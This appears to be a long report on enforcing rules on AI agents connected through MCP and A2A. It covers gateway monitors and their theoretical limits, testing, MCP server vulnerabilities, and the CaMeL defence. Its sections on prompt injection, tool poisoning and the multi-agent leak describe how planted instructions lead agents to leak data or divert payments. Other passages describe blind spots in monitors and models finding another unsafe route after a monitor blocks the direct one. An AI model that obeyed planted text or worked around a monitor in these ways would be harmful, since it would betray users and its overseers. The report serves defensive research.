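Researchers have built such gateways for MCP. In the one described in *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), an agent must state a purpose before each tool call, and a policy engine outside the model checks the request against rules written by the company that runs the agent. In the paper's banking example, an agent can get permission to send money only if it already has permission to read the balance. The payment permission covers one payment and expires after 30 seconds. The recipient must also appear in a source the company trusts, such as the customer's instruction, and the gateway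 refuses the payment if the recipient comes only from a document the agent read. An agent can give another agent permission for the same action, but that permission cannot last longer or allow more calls than its own. Under the default settings, three suspicious or refused calls in a row cut the agent off from its tools.

The two researchers tested this against about 2,000 simulated cases of prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. An agent running on GPT-5.4 carried out none of the attacks and completed its users' tasks almost as often as it did without the gateway. But the guarantee depends on the rules, so if the company marks the wrong source as trusted, the gateway will approve the wrong payment.

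### Rules whose breach shows at a definite point

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proves that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. The monitor watches a program's steps and halts the program if the next step would break the rule. It bases that decision only on the program's steps up to that point, without access to the code, later steps or what the program would have done in other circumstances.

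The word has a technical meaning here and need not involve anybody's safety. A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens, where every breach shows at a definite point and nothing that follows can repair it. If P is the set of runs that obey the rule, s is a run and s[1..i] is its first i steps, then:

s ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀t: s[1..i]·t ∉ P

In words, any run that breaks the rule has some step i after which every possible continuation t also breaks it.

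A gateway can enforce a spending cap without looking inside the agent. It keeps a running total and allows a new charge only if the new total would stay within €300. After a charge of €250, it refuses a second charge of €60, which would bring the total to €310. A €300 limit on each message separately would let both charges through. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies the theory to AI agents and shows that gates can enforce caps like this one for any number of recipients, with a separate counter for each recipient and day. They can also enforce a rule that an agent sends nothing after its user has revoked access.

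Schneider's result also excludes some rules that a customer would care about, such as a rule that a customer who pays must eventually receive the service. A seller who has taken the money and delivered nothing can still deliver tomorrow, so there is no moment at which the rule has definitely been broken. A monitor can block the seller's other actions until it delivers, but the seller can still do nothing.

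Adding a deadline, such as requiring a ticket within ten minutes of payment, turns the rule into a safety property. A monitor still cannot prevent the breach, because it cannot stop time from passing, but it can record that the ticket was late. That may be enough if a contract then entitles the customer to a refund.

The monitor also has to observe every relevant step. One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. Enforcing it takes one bit of memory, which records whether the program has read a file yet. But the rule holds only if the monitor detects every way of sending a message, and a large system may have many. Similarly, an agent with a spending cap at one payment tool may be able to pay through another tool or a shop's website.

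A company that runs an agent on its own computers can force all of the agent's traffic through one gateway. The customer in the flight example cannot do this, because the customer's gateway carries the messages to the travel agent but not the charge, which passes between the airline and the payment company. The payment company sees the charge but not the €300 limit.

### Monitors that can hold a message back

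Five years later, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can suppress the program's actions and insert its own than if it can only halt the program. To enforce a rule that a group of actions must happen completely or not at all, the monitor holds back each action while reporting to the program that it has succeeded, then releases them together once the group is complete. In the same way, it can enforce a rule that anything an agent does must eventually be recorded in an audit log.

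For the flight booking, such a gateway could hold the card charge until the airline issues the ticket. This works only if nobody needs the charge to go through first. If the airline's ticketing system waits for the money, both sides will wait forever. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email, where a monitor cannot wait for the reply to a message before deciding whether to send it. Ray proves that a gate in front of irreversible actions can enforce strictly fewer rules than their monitor can. His example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, which the gate cannot enforce because it cannot take back a payment that has gone through.

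A tool's designer can make a rule like "no ticket, no charge" enforceable by a gateway that knows nothing about the airline's agent. If the payment tool has separate calls to reserve an amount and to collect it, the gateway can let the reservation through and hold the collection until the ticket exists.

### Rules that compare possible runs

Suppressing and inserting messages does not help enforce rules that no single run can break. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) named these rules and gave a general theory of them. A hyperproperty is a rule about the whole set of runs a system could produce. One example is that the average response time across all runs must be below one second, since one slow run does not break this rule if the others are fast enough.

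Confidentiality is the more important case. Suppose a program holds a secret that is either 0 or 1, and may output 0, 1 or the secret. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A second program always outputs the secret, so it leaks everything, but each of its runs is also a possible run of the first program. If the secret is 1 and an observer sees a 1, either program could have produced it.

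In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in an AI assistant that schedules meetings. The assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slots are free and busy, but the meeting is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free in both runs, so each offer is allowed. But the choice depends on why the user is busy, and a colleague who noticed the pattern could work out when the user had interviews.

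A monitor that checks one run at a time cannot catch violations of this rule. A single run always complies, because there is nothing to compare it with, so a monitor that never raises a false alarm must let every run through.

Nine language models also judged ten versions of the scenario, three times each. When the judges saw one action at a time, eight never blocked the leak in 30 attempts. The ninth blocked it three times, which was little different from the one time it blocked a harmless control. When the judges saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak every time and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it 17 times out of 30. The scenarios were synthetic and small, but the contrast is good evidence that the judges missed the leak because they saw only one action at a time, not because they were bad at recognising leaks.

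Someone who controls the agent can compare two runs that differ only in the secret. Clarkson and Schneider proved that if two runs are enough to show a breach, a checker can run two copies of the system side by side and treat the rule as an ordinary safety property of the pair. An outsider who exchanges messages with a working assistant cannot make this comparison, because the user's real calendar holds only one reason for each busy slot.

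A company that cannot compare runs has two other options. It can adopt a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce. Schneider points out that monitors sold as preventing leaks do this, for example by blocking all messages once a program has read something private. That rule would stop the scheduling assistant from answering anyone. The company can instead limit what the agent sees. If the calendar tool returns only "free" or "busy", the assistant cannot leak a reason it never received. This replaces a requirement on the agent's reasoning with one on the tool's interface. However, the assistant can no longer suggest moving an unimportant meeting, because it does not know which meetings are unimportant.

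Some gradual leaks are easier to stop. In another experiment, Pandey and colleagues gave an agent permission to share a limited amount of calendar information. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the agent's purpose still left 20 breaches. A guard that added up what the agent had already disclosed left none, and it blocked none of the 60 harmless runs. As with a spending cap, a breach can be detected at a definite point, when the total passes the limit.

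### What gateways have achieved in tests

Gateways that apply fixed rules have the best measured results. Progent, for example, checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a set of symbolic rules. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports Progent's revised results on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. With Progent, the share of tasks that agents completed fell slightly when they were not under attack, from 79.4% to 76.3%, and rose when they were, from 54.0% to 61.3%.

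Fixed checks can also improve ordinary work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes short programs that compare a call's arguments with the database before the call goes through. These programs raised the share of tasks that agents completed, because some of the blocked calls would have silently corrupted records and made the task impossible to finish.

*NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns a company's written policy into such rules. On the banking and Slack tasks, between 44% and 70% of attacks succeeded against unprotected agents. Behind the gate, none of the attacks that the benchmark counted as successful involved a forbidden action. But the benchmark's count left out payments that attackers diverted to people the customer had paid before. In one travel task, an agent also emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, which the written policy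 did not forbid.

Singh and Srinivasa found a related gap in their own small study. One of their rules approved the destination of a status report. When an attacker's text told the agent to add a secret to the report, the rule let the secret through because the destination hadn't changed. In both cases the gate enforced its rules correctly, and the harm came from something the rules didn't cover.

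Rules about meaning are harder to enforce. A gateway can count euros, but to enforce a rule against emailing personal data to strangers it has to recognise personal data, usually by asking another language model. Ray tested a gate that used a small model as the judge. It cut the attack success rate from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of all calls, and the agent completed 18.0% of tasks instead of 25.4%. Blocking also changed what the agent did next. In a paired rerun of 389 attacked tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, and five succeeded only with it.

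The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes models finding another unsafe route after a monitor blocks the direct one. It rates runtime monitors as the most practical method now available, but their guarantees cover only the next step or a short sequence of steps, and a task can still go wrong when every step passes the monitor's checks.

Telling an agent the rules does not replace a gate that checks its calls. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), an agent that had not seen the policy broke it in more than 98% of the test episodes designed to provoke a breach. An agent with the policy in its instructions still broke it in 13% to 15% of them. A separate model trained to check each call reduced this to about 8%.

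The most thorough protection comes from changing the agent's design. In CaMeL, one part of the agent plans the work without reading untrusted text, so the text cannot change the plan. Singh and Srinivasa report that it completes 77% of AgentDojo tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. But requiring every agent to use this design would be a design standard, and a company receiving an agent's messages could not tell from them whether its maker had complied.

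### Testing a product with a hidden inside

A company could also test an agent before connecting to it. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) describes a test method that gives a complete guarantee for simple systems, meaning those with a fixed number of states, where the current state and the latest input determine both the response and the next state.

A hypothetical booking service has four states (no booking, seat held, seat paid for and booking cancelled) and accepts five inputs (hold, pay, change seat, cancel and ask for the status). For each combination of state and input, a tester puts the service into that state, sends that input, and then sends a few more inputs whose responses show which state the service has reached. The extra inputs matter because a service might answer "paid" correctly but move to the wrong state, so that a later cancellation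 brings no refund. Chow showed that testing each input once in each state, without these checks, can miss such errors.

The product may also have states that the specification does not mention. To find them, the tester has to insert every possible sequence of inputs, up to some length, before identifying the state. Let n be the number of states in the specification, k the number of inputs and m the largest number of states that the product might have. Chow's paper does not print a formula for the number of tests, but *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) puts it at the order of:

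n² × k^(m−n+1)

For the booking service, n is 4 and k is 5. If the product has no extra states, m is also 4, and if it may have up to four extra states, m is 8:

m = 4: 4² × 5¹ = 80 tests

m = 8: 4² × 5⁵ = 50,000 tests

The formula gives a rough upper bound on the number of tests. Counting the sequences that Chow's procedure generates gives at most 63 tests in the first case and 49,203 in the second. Real suites can be even smaller. Chow needed 48 tests for a process control module with five states and four inputs, where the formula gives 100.

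*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains that if a product has no extra states and passes the tests, it gives the same outputs as the specification for all of the infinitely many possible inputs. Eighty tests would show whether the booking service does so, provided that the limit on its states is correct.

The tester cannot find the limit on a product's number of states by testing, as *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) explains. If the longest test has 100 inputs, a product could behave perfectly for 100 inputs and differently from the 101st. There is usually no sensible way to guess a small limit from outside either, because each yes-or-no fact that a product remembers can double its states. If the booking service remembers whether a customer has ever complained, it may have eight states instead of four, which raises the number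 of tests from 80 to 50,000. With one more such fact it may have 16 states, and the formula gives about 19.5 billion tests.

Chow wrote that human judgement must supply the limit, and he usually based his estimate on the design he was checking. His limit, m, was on the number of states in the correct version, and later researchers applied it to the product under test. Somebody who sees only the interface has no design to base an estimate on. A standard could require the maker to declare a limit, but nobody could verify it by exchanging messages, so the guarantee depends on knowing something about the inside of the product.

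This may be acceptable for a conventional payment tool behind MCP, which takes a few fixed inputs and whose maker can document its states. It is infeasible for an agent built on a language model, because the agent's next reply can depend on everything in the conversation so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the pieces of words that such models process), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations of 1,000 tokens. Chow's method also assumes that the same input in the same state always produces the same response, but many agents respond differently from one run to the next.

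### Sampling agents that vary between runs

For an agent that varies, a tester can estimate how often it fails. Suppose it fails in a proportion p of cases. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on p at 95% confidence, the tester finds the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 3,000 clean trials, p is about 0.001, or 0.1%. The earlier figures for fuzes and the YFQ-42A's autopilot come from this calculation. It requires no assumption about the agent's states, and the tester needs access only to the interface. Small samples give much looser limits. Pandey and colleagues found no instance of the calendar leak in 80 trials of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which limits the rate to 3.7%. For two other kinds of breach, they ran ten trials each without a failure, which limits the rate for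 each to 26%.

Even a 0.1% failure rate may be too high for a heavily used agent. An agent that takes a million bookings a year for an airline could pass its test without a failure and still fail on 1,000 of them.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If a tester runs 30 booking requests 100 times each, there are 3,000 trials. But if the agent always handles the same request the same way, those trials are only as informative as 30, and the limit is about 9.5%. The AgentDojo results have a milder form of this problem, because the 949 attacks pair 97 user tasks with 35 attacker goals, and many share a task or a goal.

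Trial results apply only to the conditions tested. A tester who draws requests from last month's customers learns how the agent handles customers like those. An attacker looks for requests the tester did not think of, and an agent that fails on 0.1% of ordinary emails may fail every time on one particular email. The limit also applies only to the version tested. If the maker updates the agent monthly, maintaining the 0.1% limit takes 36,000 trials a year. That would be ruinously expensive with artillery shells but may be affordable with software, at least where testing a booking does not require buying a real ticket.

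Finally, testing depends on recognising failures correctly. Pandey and colleagues at first found what looked like a significant leak in Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they read the outputs, they saw that the agent had offered identical slots in both conditions, and that their software had been counting a word whose phrasing happened to differ. Singh and Srinivasa's detector made the opposite error and missed secrets that the agent sent in encoded form. Missed failures weaken the limit that clean trials place on the failure rate. If a detector catches only 80% of failures, 3,000 apparently clean trials put the failure rate below about 0.125%, and if it never catches a certain kind of failure, they give no limit for that kind.

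### Eight requirements on a booking agent

Applied to the agents in the flight example, these results sort the requirements as follows.

| Requirement | How to enforce it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment request states an amount, a currency and a booking reference | At the interface | A format check |
| Charges for the trip total no more than €300 | At the interface | A gateway that sees every charge, remembers the total and knows the limit |
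| The customer approves before any charge | At the interface | An approval message that the gateway can verify |
| The ticket arrives within ten minutes of payment | At the interface, but only after the breach | A clock, a log and somebody who can order a refund |
| The agent books what the customer meant | By statistical testing | Realistic requests with known right answers, and new trials after each update |
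| The agent's offers do not depend on confidential information | By statistical testing | Repeated runs in which only the secret changes |
| The travel agent keeps no copy of the passport number after the booking | With design knowledge or evidence about the maker's process | Access to the company's storage, or an audit of how it handles data |
| No rare condition makes the agent misbehave | With design knowledge or evidence about the maker's process | Access to the code, and records of how the maker trained and tested the model |

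The last row is weaker for AI agents than for fuzes. An engineer with full access to a language model still has nothing comparable to a fuze's logic diagram, so most of the evidence has to come from the maker's process, such as what data it used, which failures it looked for and who approved the release.

Changing the interface can make some requirements easier to enforce without looking inside. The travel agent needs the passport number only to pass it on to the airline. If the customer's phone sent the number directly to the airline and gave the travel agent a reference code instead, the travel agent would have no passport number to delete. The airline would still hold the number, so an auditor would have to visit only the airline instead of both companies.

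## Does a common interface make agents more secure?

A company whose agents connect directly to their tools has to build login checks, spending limits and logging into every connection. If the agents and tools all use MCP, the company can send the traffic through one gateway and do the work once. Similarly, when the maintainers of one of MCP's shared software kits repair a flaw, every product built on that kit gets the repair with its next update.

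A flaw in a shared kit spreads to the software built with it. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reviewed 119 public vulnerability records as of February 2026 and identified 24 that concerned MCP, in servers, clients and shared kits. A common protocol also makes it easy to connect an agent to a tool that nobody has examined, much as a common calibre let Ukrainian crews load shells that nobody had tested in their guns.

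### Open by default

Developers first used MCP to connect a program to tools on the same computer, where the operating system controls access. The first version of the specification, in November 2024, therefore had no binding rules on authentication. MCP adopted OAuth in March 2025, but a server can still follow the specification without using it. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) attributes the lack of logins on servers to the usual tools for creating them, which leave out a login unless the developer adds one.

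Three studies used different methods to measure how many servers are open. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find likely servers, contacted each one and confirmed 7,973. Padilla drew on eleven sources, confirmed 640 servers during July 2026 and ran security tests on 414 of them. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, searched the source code of 14,353 entries in the official MCP registry for patterns that suggest a weakness, without contacting any servers. Just over half of the findings Kraishan checked by hand were real, and the study corrects its totals for this.

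| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Live servers with no authentication | 40.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Live servers without OAuth | 69.6% |
| Padilla | Tested servers without OAuth | 91.8% |
| Padilla | Live servers on 21 July that let anyone call a tool | 22.8% |
| Kraishan | Registered servers whose code leaves them open to the network | 6.8% |

The highest figure is the least informative because a server without OAuth may still require a secret key. Padilla could test only servers that answered the test messages, which overrepresents open ones. Kraishan's figure is low partly because many registered servers run only on their user's own computer and need no login. Probably between a fifth and two fifths of servers on the public internet are open to anyone.

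Many of these servers do no harm by being open. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection and found mostly tests and demonstrations. But one let any visitor query a company's internal customer database, which held more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. Padilla confirmed 68 vulnerabilities by hand across the 414 servers, and found that 193 of 464 servers had disappeared three days later. This makes repairs hard to verify, because the same faulty code can reappear at another address.

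### Valid messages, unsafe tools

MCP servers follow the message format very closely. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally installed servers at random and tried to start each one. Only 195 started, but none of their 2,766 tools had a serious error in its schema. MCP also has optional labels that warn an agent about risks, such as whether a tool can delete data, but 58.8% of the tools had no labels. A format check would therefore have passed every tool, even though an agent would have had to guess which of the unlabelled ones were dangerous.

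An agent guesses what a tool does mainly from its description, which MCP does not check against the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers and found a mismatch in 9.93%. Most often the description promised something the code could not do. The paper also illustrates undisclosed behaviour with a tool described as a weather query that stores the city the user asked about and reports it to an analytics service. The exact percentage is uncertain because a language model judged the mismatches. Outdated documentation alone would produce many such mismatches without any bad intent.

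Other flaws come from code that passes outside text to a sensitive operation without checking it. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 39,884 open-source server repositories for three types of this flaw and confirmed 106 new vulnerabilities by getting an agent to trigger each one. The true number is probably higher, because the scan covered only those three types and a few programming languages.

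Tools that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. Suppose one tool runs commands but refuses any request containing a forbidden one, and another tool on the same server saves files. A caller may be able to put the forbidden command in a file and have the first tool run the file, because that tool checks only the request. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such combinations on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. Their software produced 27,123 reports, 8,422 of them involving more than one tool. Most reports remain unconfirmed, but the team checked 150 from a sample of 100 servers and reproduced 124, including 19 of the 20 that involved combinations. None of the 19 worked when the team called only the last tool in the chain, so a reviewer testing that tool alone would have missed them.

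Combinations grow as fast here as they do in artillery. The servers had about nine tools each on average. An agent connected to five such servers has 45 tools, which make:

45 × 44 / 2 = 990 pairs

Only 180 of these pairs are within a single server. The other 810 combine tools from different servers, which may have different makers. Zha and colleagues did not examine cross-server pairs, and nobody has to approve one before an agent uses it.

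### How data becomes an instruction

A language model receives its user's request, its tool descriptions and the tools' results all as text. The message format may label each part, but it doesn't force the model to treat a web page only as information. Prompt injection exploits this. If an AI travel agent mistakes an instruction an attacker wrote in a hotel review for a request from its customer, it may send the customer's details to a stranger, and every message could still follow the protocol.

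Tool descriptions give attackers another way to manipulate an agent, because the model reads them before choosing a tool. The owner of a server can write a description that steers the model towards that server or gets it to hand over more data than the job needs. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. An owner can also publish an accurate description, wait for users to approve the tool and then change the description.

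Kraishan found no openly poisoned description on any of the 14,353 servers. Crude attacks of this kind are therefore rare in the registry, although a search for known patterns would miss carefully worded ones. The scanners that users rely on have also missed many attacks. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) built 120 malicious servers covering 12 types of attack and tested two scanners on them, one of which caught only four.

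Changes after approval are much more common, though most are probably innocent. Kraishan found that 40.6% of the 8,900 servers with more than one registered version had changed what they advertised without changing any identifier. Most of these changes were rewritten descriptions. But 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name, and MCP does not notify clients that have already installed a server when it moves. The registry keeps no record of tool definitions, so nobody can use it to check whether a tool still does what users approved. NATO would be in a similar position if it let factories change a cartridge without sending new samples.

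### Authorization, signatures and permissions

Each defence available at the interface deals with part of this. Authorization controls who may use a server, if developers implement it correctly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The sample was not random, since they had to leave out, among others, 316 servers behind strict corporate access controls, which may be better protected. Still, the result shows that support for OAuth is weak evidence that a server's access control works.

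The most common flaws, found on 96.6% of the servers, involved automatic registration, which lets a new client register with a server without prior arrangement. An open protocol needs something like this, because the makers of thousands of clients cannot each sign an agreement with every server. Armed forces can avoid the problem because they know which radios they have issued.

Digital signatures could reveal unannounced changes to tool descriptions. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each tool description carry a signature from its issuer and each agent an identity card naming its developer, software, operator and setting. Permissions could only become narrower as they passed between parties. The proposal has no test results yet. A signature would show who issued a description and whether somebody had altered it, but not whether it was true. Nearly all the inaccurate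 descriptions that Shi and colleagues found could carry valid signatures.

Clients can get some of this protection without a new standard. Kraishan recommends that they record a server's host and software package on first use and alert the user if either changes. This would catch the 370 moves, but not a server that changed its behaviour while keeping the same address.

Restricted permissions, such as Progent's rules for tool calls, have the best test results of the interface defences. But a company has to set them for combinations of tools as well as for each tool. A rule that allowed both the command and file tools, for example, would leave the gap open.

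### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL instead changes how the agent works inside. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to divide an agent between two language models, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026). Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the hotel invoice in their inbox. The first model receives the request and the tool descriptions, but not the inbox. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.

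The interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs that program. To extract the account number, it gives the email to the second model, which cannot use tools and can only return a value. The interpreter labels each value with its source and checks it against the owner's policies before every tool call.

An instruction hidden in the email therefore cannot add a second payment, but it can still make the second model return the wrong account number. To prevent that, the owner needs a policy that blocks payments to any account found only in an email. That policy would also block a payment to the real hotel if the user had never paid it before, so somebody would have to approve it.

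Separating a planner from a reader, as in CaMeL, gives much stronger results than labelling text as untrusted. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports attacks that disguise a request for private data. Data leaked in 21.2% of cases without separation, in 38.8% when the untrusted text arrived through its own channel, and in 32.5% with SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions in data. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs differed by about 13 points, so the order of the three means little. With the planner and reader separated, the leak rate was zero.

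Formal proof supports the test results. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) expresses a CaMeL agent in a formal language and proves limits on which outputs untrusted input can affect. *CaMeLoT*, published in September 2026, extends CaMeL by checking a plan before it runs against rules written in temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. These can include rules that something must eventually happen, which a gateway that can only halt an agent cannot enforce. Even so, checking that a plan includes a step for collecting the ticket does not guarantee that the airline will issue one.

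The main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with several agents working together on 112 professional tasks. Across five models, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 points, compared with the seven-point loss on AgentDojo. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so it may shrink as models improve.

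One difficulty is that CaMeL's planner must write code to handle a tool's output without seeing any of it. The researchers had to add a definition of the output to every tool description before CaMeL worked reasonably well. MCP requires such a definition for a tool's inputs but not for its outputs. CaMeL also trusts tool descriptions, so a false one can mislead the planner. Even a good internal design therefore depends on accurate information from the interface.

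### Two protected agents can fail together

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that protecting each agent does not protect the group. They gave CaMeL to a coordinating agent and two others, one that queried a database and one that sent messages. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

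The database agent and the coordinator both correctly treated the planted text as data. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated everything in the request as an instruction from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the outside address. The researchers proved that this weakness affects any hierarchy of two or more such agents in which one can use an untrusted tool result in its instructions to another. The airline's agent in the flight example would have the same weakness if it treated everything the travel agent sent as the customer's wishes.

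The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request two fields, one for instructions and one for data. The sending agent's interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool out of the instruction field, and the receiving agent's planner never sees the contents of the data field. The researchers tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. The second field reduced completion of the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points.

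Newer models make the security benefit harder to measure. None of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, whereas 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1. Peters-Gill and colleagues note, however, that attackers who adapt their methods have beaten every leading model in larger tests.

A protocol committee could easily add the two fields to A2A, which already lets a message carry text and structured data as separate parts. But the fields protect an agent only if the sender keeps track of which words came from a tool and the receiver keeps its planner from reading the data. An airline that received a divided message could not tell whether the travel agent had sorted its contents properly, and *The Framing Gap* shows that a separate channel achieves little when the same model reads both channels.

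### Certified equipment behind a common signal

Armed forces face a similar problem when they identify aircraft. In identification friend or foe, a radar station or aircraft sends a coded question, and a transponder on the aircraft being identified replies. NATO standardises the signals in STANAG 4193 so that equipment from different countries can work together. In the secure modes, a cryptographic unit with a secret key encrypts the exchange. Link 16 also combines a common message format with cryptographic equipment.

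A reply is trustworthy only if the key stays secret and the unit works properly, which the common format does not ensure. The US National Security Agency therefore certifies the equipment that protects classified information, but it does not publish its full criteria. The equivalent for unclassified government systems, FIPS 140-3, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*, is public. The US standards institute NIST issued it in 2019. It covers 11 areas, which include a module's interfaces but also its software, its physical security, how it stores and destroys keys, how it tests itself and how the maker controls its development.

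The maker must also describe the module as a finite-state model, which is information that an outside tester of the booking service lacked. This kind of certification combines interface, performance and design requirements, and laboratories need the maker's cooperation to carry it out.

CaMeL's interpreter is ordinary software and could have a comparable description, unlike a language model. A buyer could require a certified interpreter while leaving the choice of model to the maker, as an air force can require a certified cryptographic unit without designing the rest of the radio. The buyer would still need assurance that the agent was running the certified version. Armed forces get some assurance by controlling who receives the keys, so a correct reply normally comes from approved equipment.

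Even then, a correct reply shows only that the aircraft has a valid key and a working transponder, not that the crew will attack the right target. Similarly, an OAuth token shows that an agent has permission to charge a card, but not that the customer wanted that charge.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A buyer may also worry about who controls a product after delivery. The Pentagon designated Anthropic, the AI company that introduced MCP, a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that the government refused any restrictions. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

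The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. An interface standard cannot remove that concern, because Claude could exchange every message correctly even if Anthropic changed how it responded to certain requests. A buyer could run a fixed copy on its own computers and test each update before accepting it, but the maker would still have trained the model. Almost any company that supplies an AI model has similar influence over it, so the government's argument could justify excluding many other suppliers.

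In August, by contrast, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Because the rulings concern different laws, neither cancels the other, but the California decision casts doubt on how far security concerns explain the Pentagon's actions. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

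## Who is accountable when agents built by different parties fail together?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has one buyer and one supplier, but a flight booked by agents can involve a travel company, an airline, a payment company and the makers of the models they use. Suppose a customer asks for a seat "under €300, with a bag" and pays €320 because the airline's agent applied the limit to the fare alone, then added the price of the bag. The travel company's agent had forwarded the request word for word, and the payment company had received a valid token and a correctly formatted charge.

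All three companies can prove that their software followed A2A and MCP. That rules out a malformed message as the cause, but it doesn't settle who owes the customer €20. Ukrainian gunners faced the same problem with the M107 shell and the newer propelling charges, because each part complied with its standard and only the combination was dangerous.

### How defence contracts divide responsibility

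Armed forces reduce the problem by paying an integrator, usually the main contractor, to make the parts work together. In a typical weapons programme, each component maker answers for meeting its specification, and the integrator answers for the assembled system. A certifying authority judges whether the system is safe to use. The government carries some risk for whatever it supplies, so a contractor given an unsuitable component can ask for more time or money.

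The YFQ-42A crash in April was an easy case under this arrangement because the fault was in General Atomics' own autopilot. Nobody had to decide whether the aircraft's maker or the supplier of its mission software was responsible.

A Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia during training, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing that the escape hatch opened outwards and that water pressure had held it shut. In Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), named after Sikorsky's parent company, the US Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about.

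Conformance protects the contractor here because the government approved the design. The court contrasted this with a case in which an officer orders stock helicopters by model number. If those have hatches that open outwards, the government has made no decision about hatches, and the maker gets no protection. Members of the armed forces generally cannot sue the government over injuries in service, so when the contractor's defence succeeds, neither the government nor the contractor pays them damages.

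An agent protocol is much closer to the order by model number. Nobody approved how the airline's agent reads a price limit, so a court following the Boyle reasoning would have no approved design to defer to. The booking also had no integrator paid to test the two agents together, and the travel agent may have picked the airline's agent a second before sending the request.

### Evidence for a dispute over €320

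A delegation chain is the series of grants that passes a person's authority to the agent that acts. Here it runs from the customer to the travel agent, then to the airline's agent, which calls the payment tool. To find where the booking went wrong, an investigator needs five kinds of evidence about each step.

| Evidence | In the booking | What an interface can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Who the agent is | The travel company's agent, then the airline's | A signed card or a credential, though a bare name proves nothing |
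| Whose authority it held | The customer's | A token that lists each party in the chain |
| The limits on that authority | €300, for the fare or for everything | A signed statement of the limit, if the parties agree on its fields |
| What it was told | The customer's sentence and the developer's own instructions | The sentence, but rarely the developer's instructions |
| What it did | Chose a fare, added a suitcase, charged €320 | The call and the receipt, but not why the agent made the choice |

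Engineers are working on the first three mostly by extending OAuth, the system MCP uses to control access. OAuth already lets a program exchange one token for another that records who is acting for whom. The new token does this in its "act" claim, a field that can nest earlier actors inside later ones. A payment company could see from it that the airline's agent was acting for the travel agent, which was acting for the customer.

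That list is inadequate in a dispute, according to *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Krishnan and Parecki, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The list identifies each actor but omits the limits that applied at each step. The authorization server also writes it alone, without a signature from the agent that delegated the job. If the travel company denied having passed the booking on, the payment company would have only the server's record as evidence.

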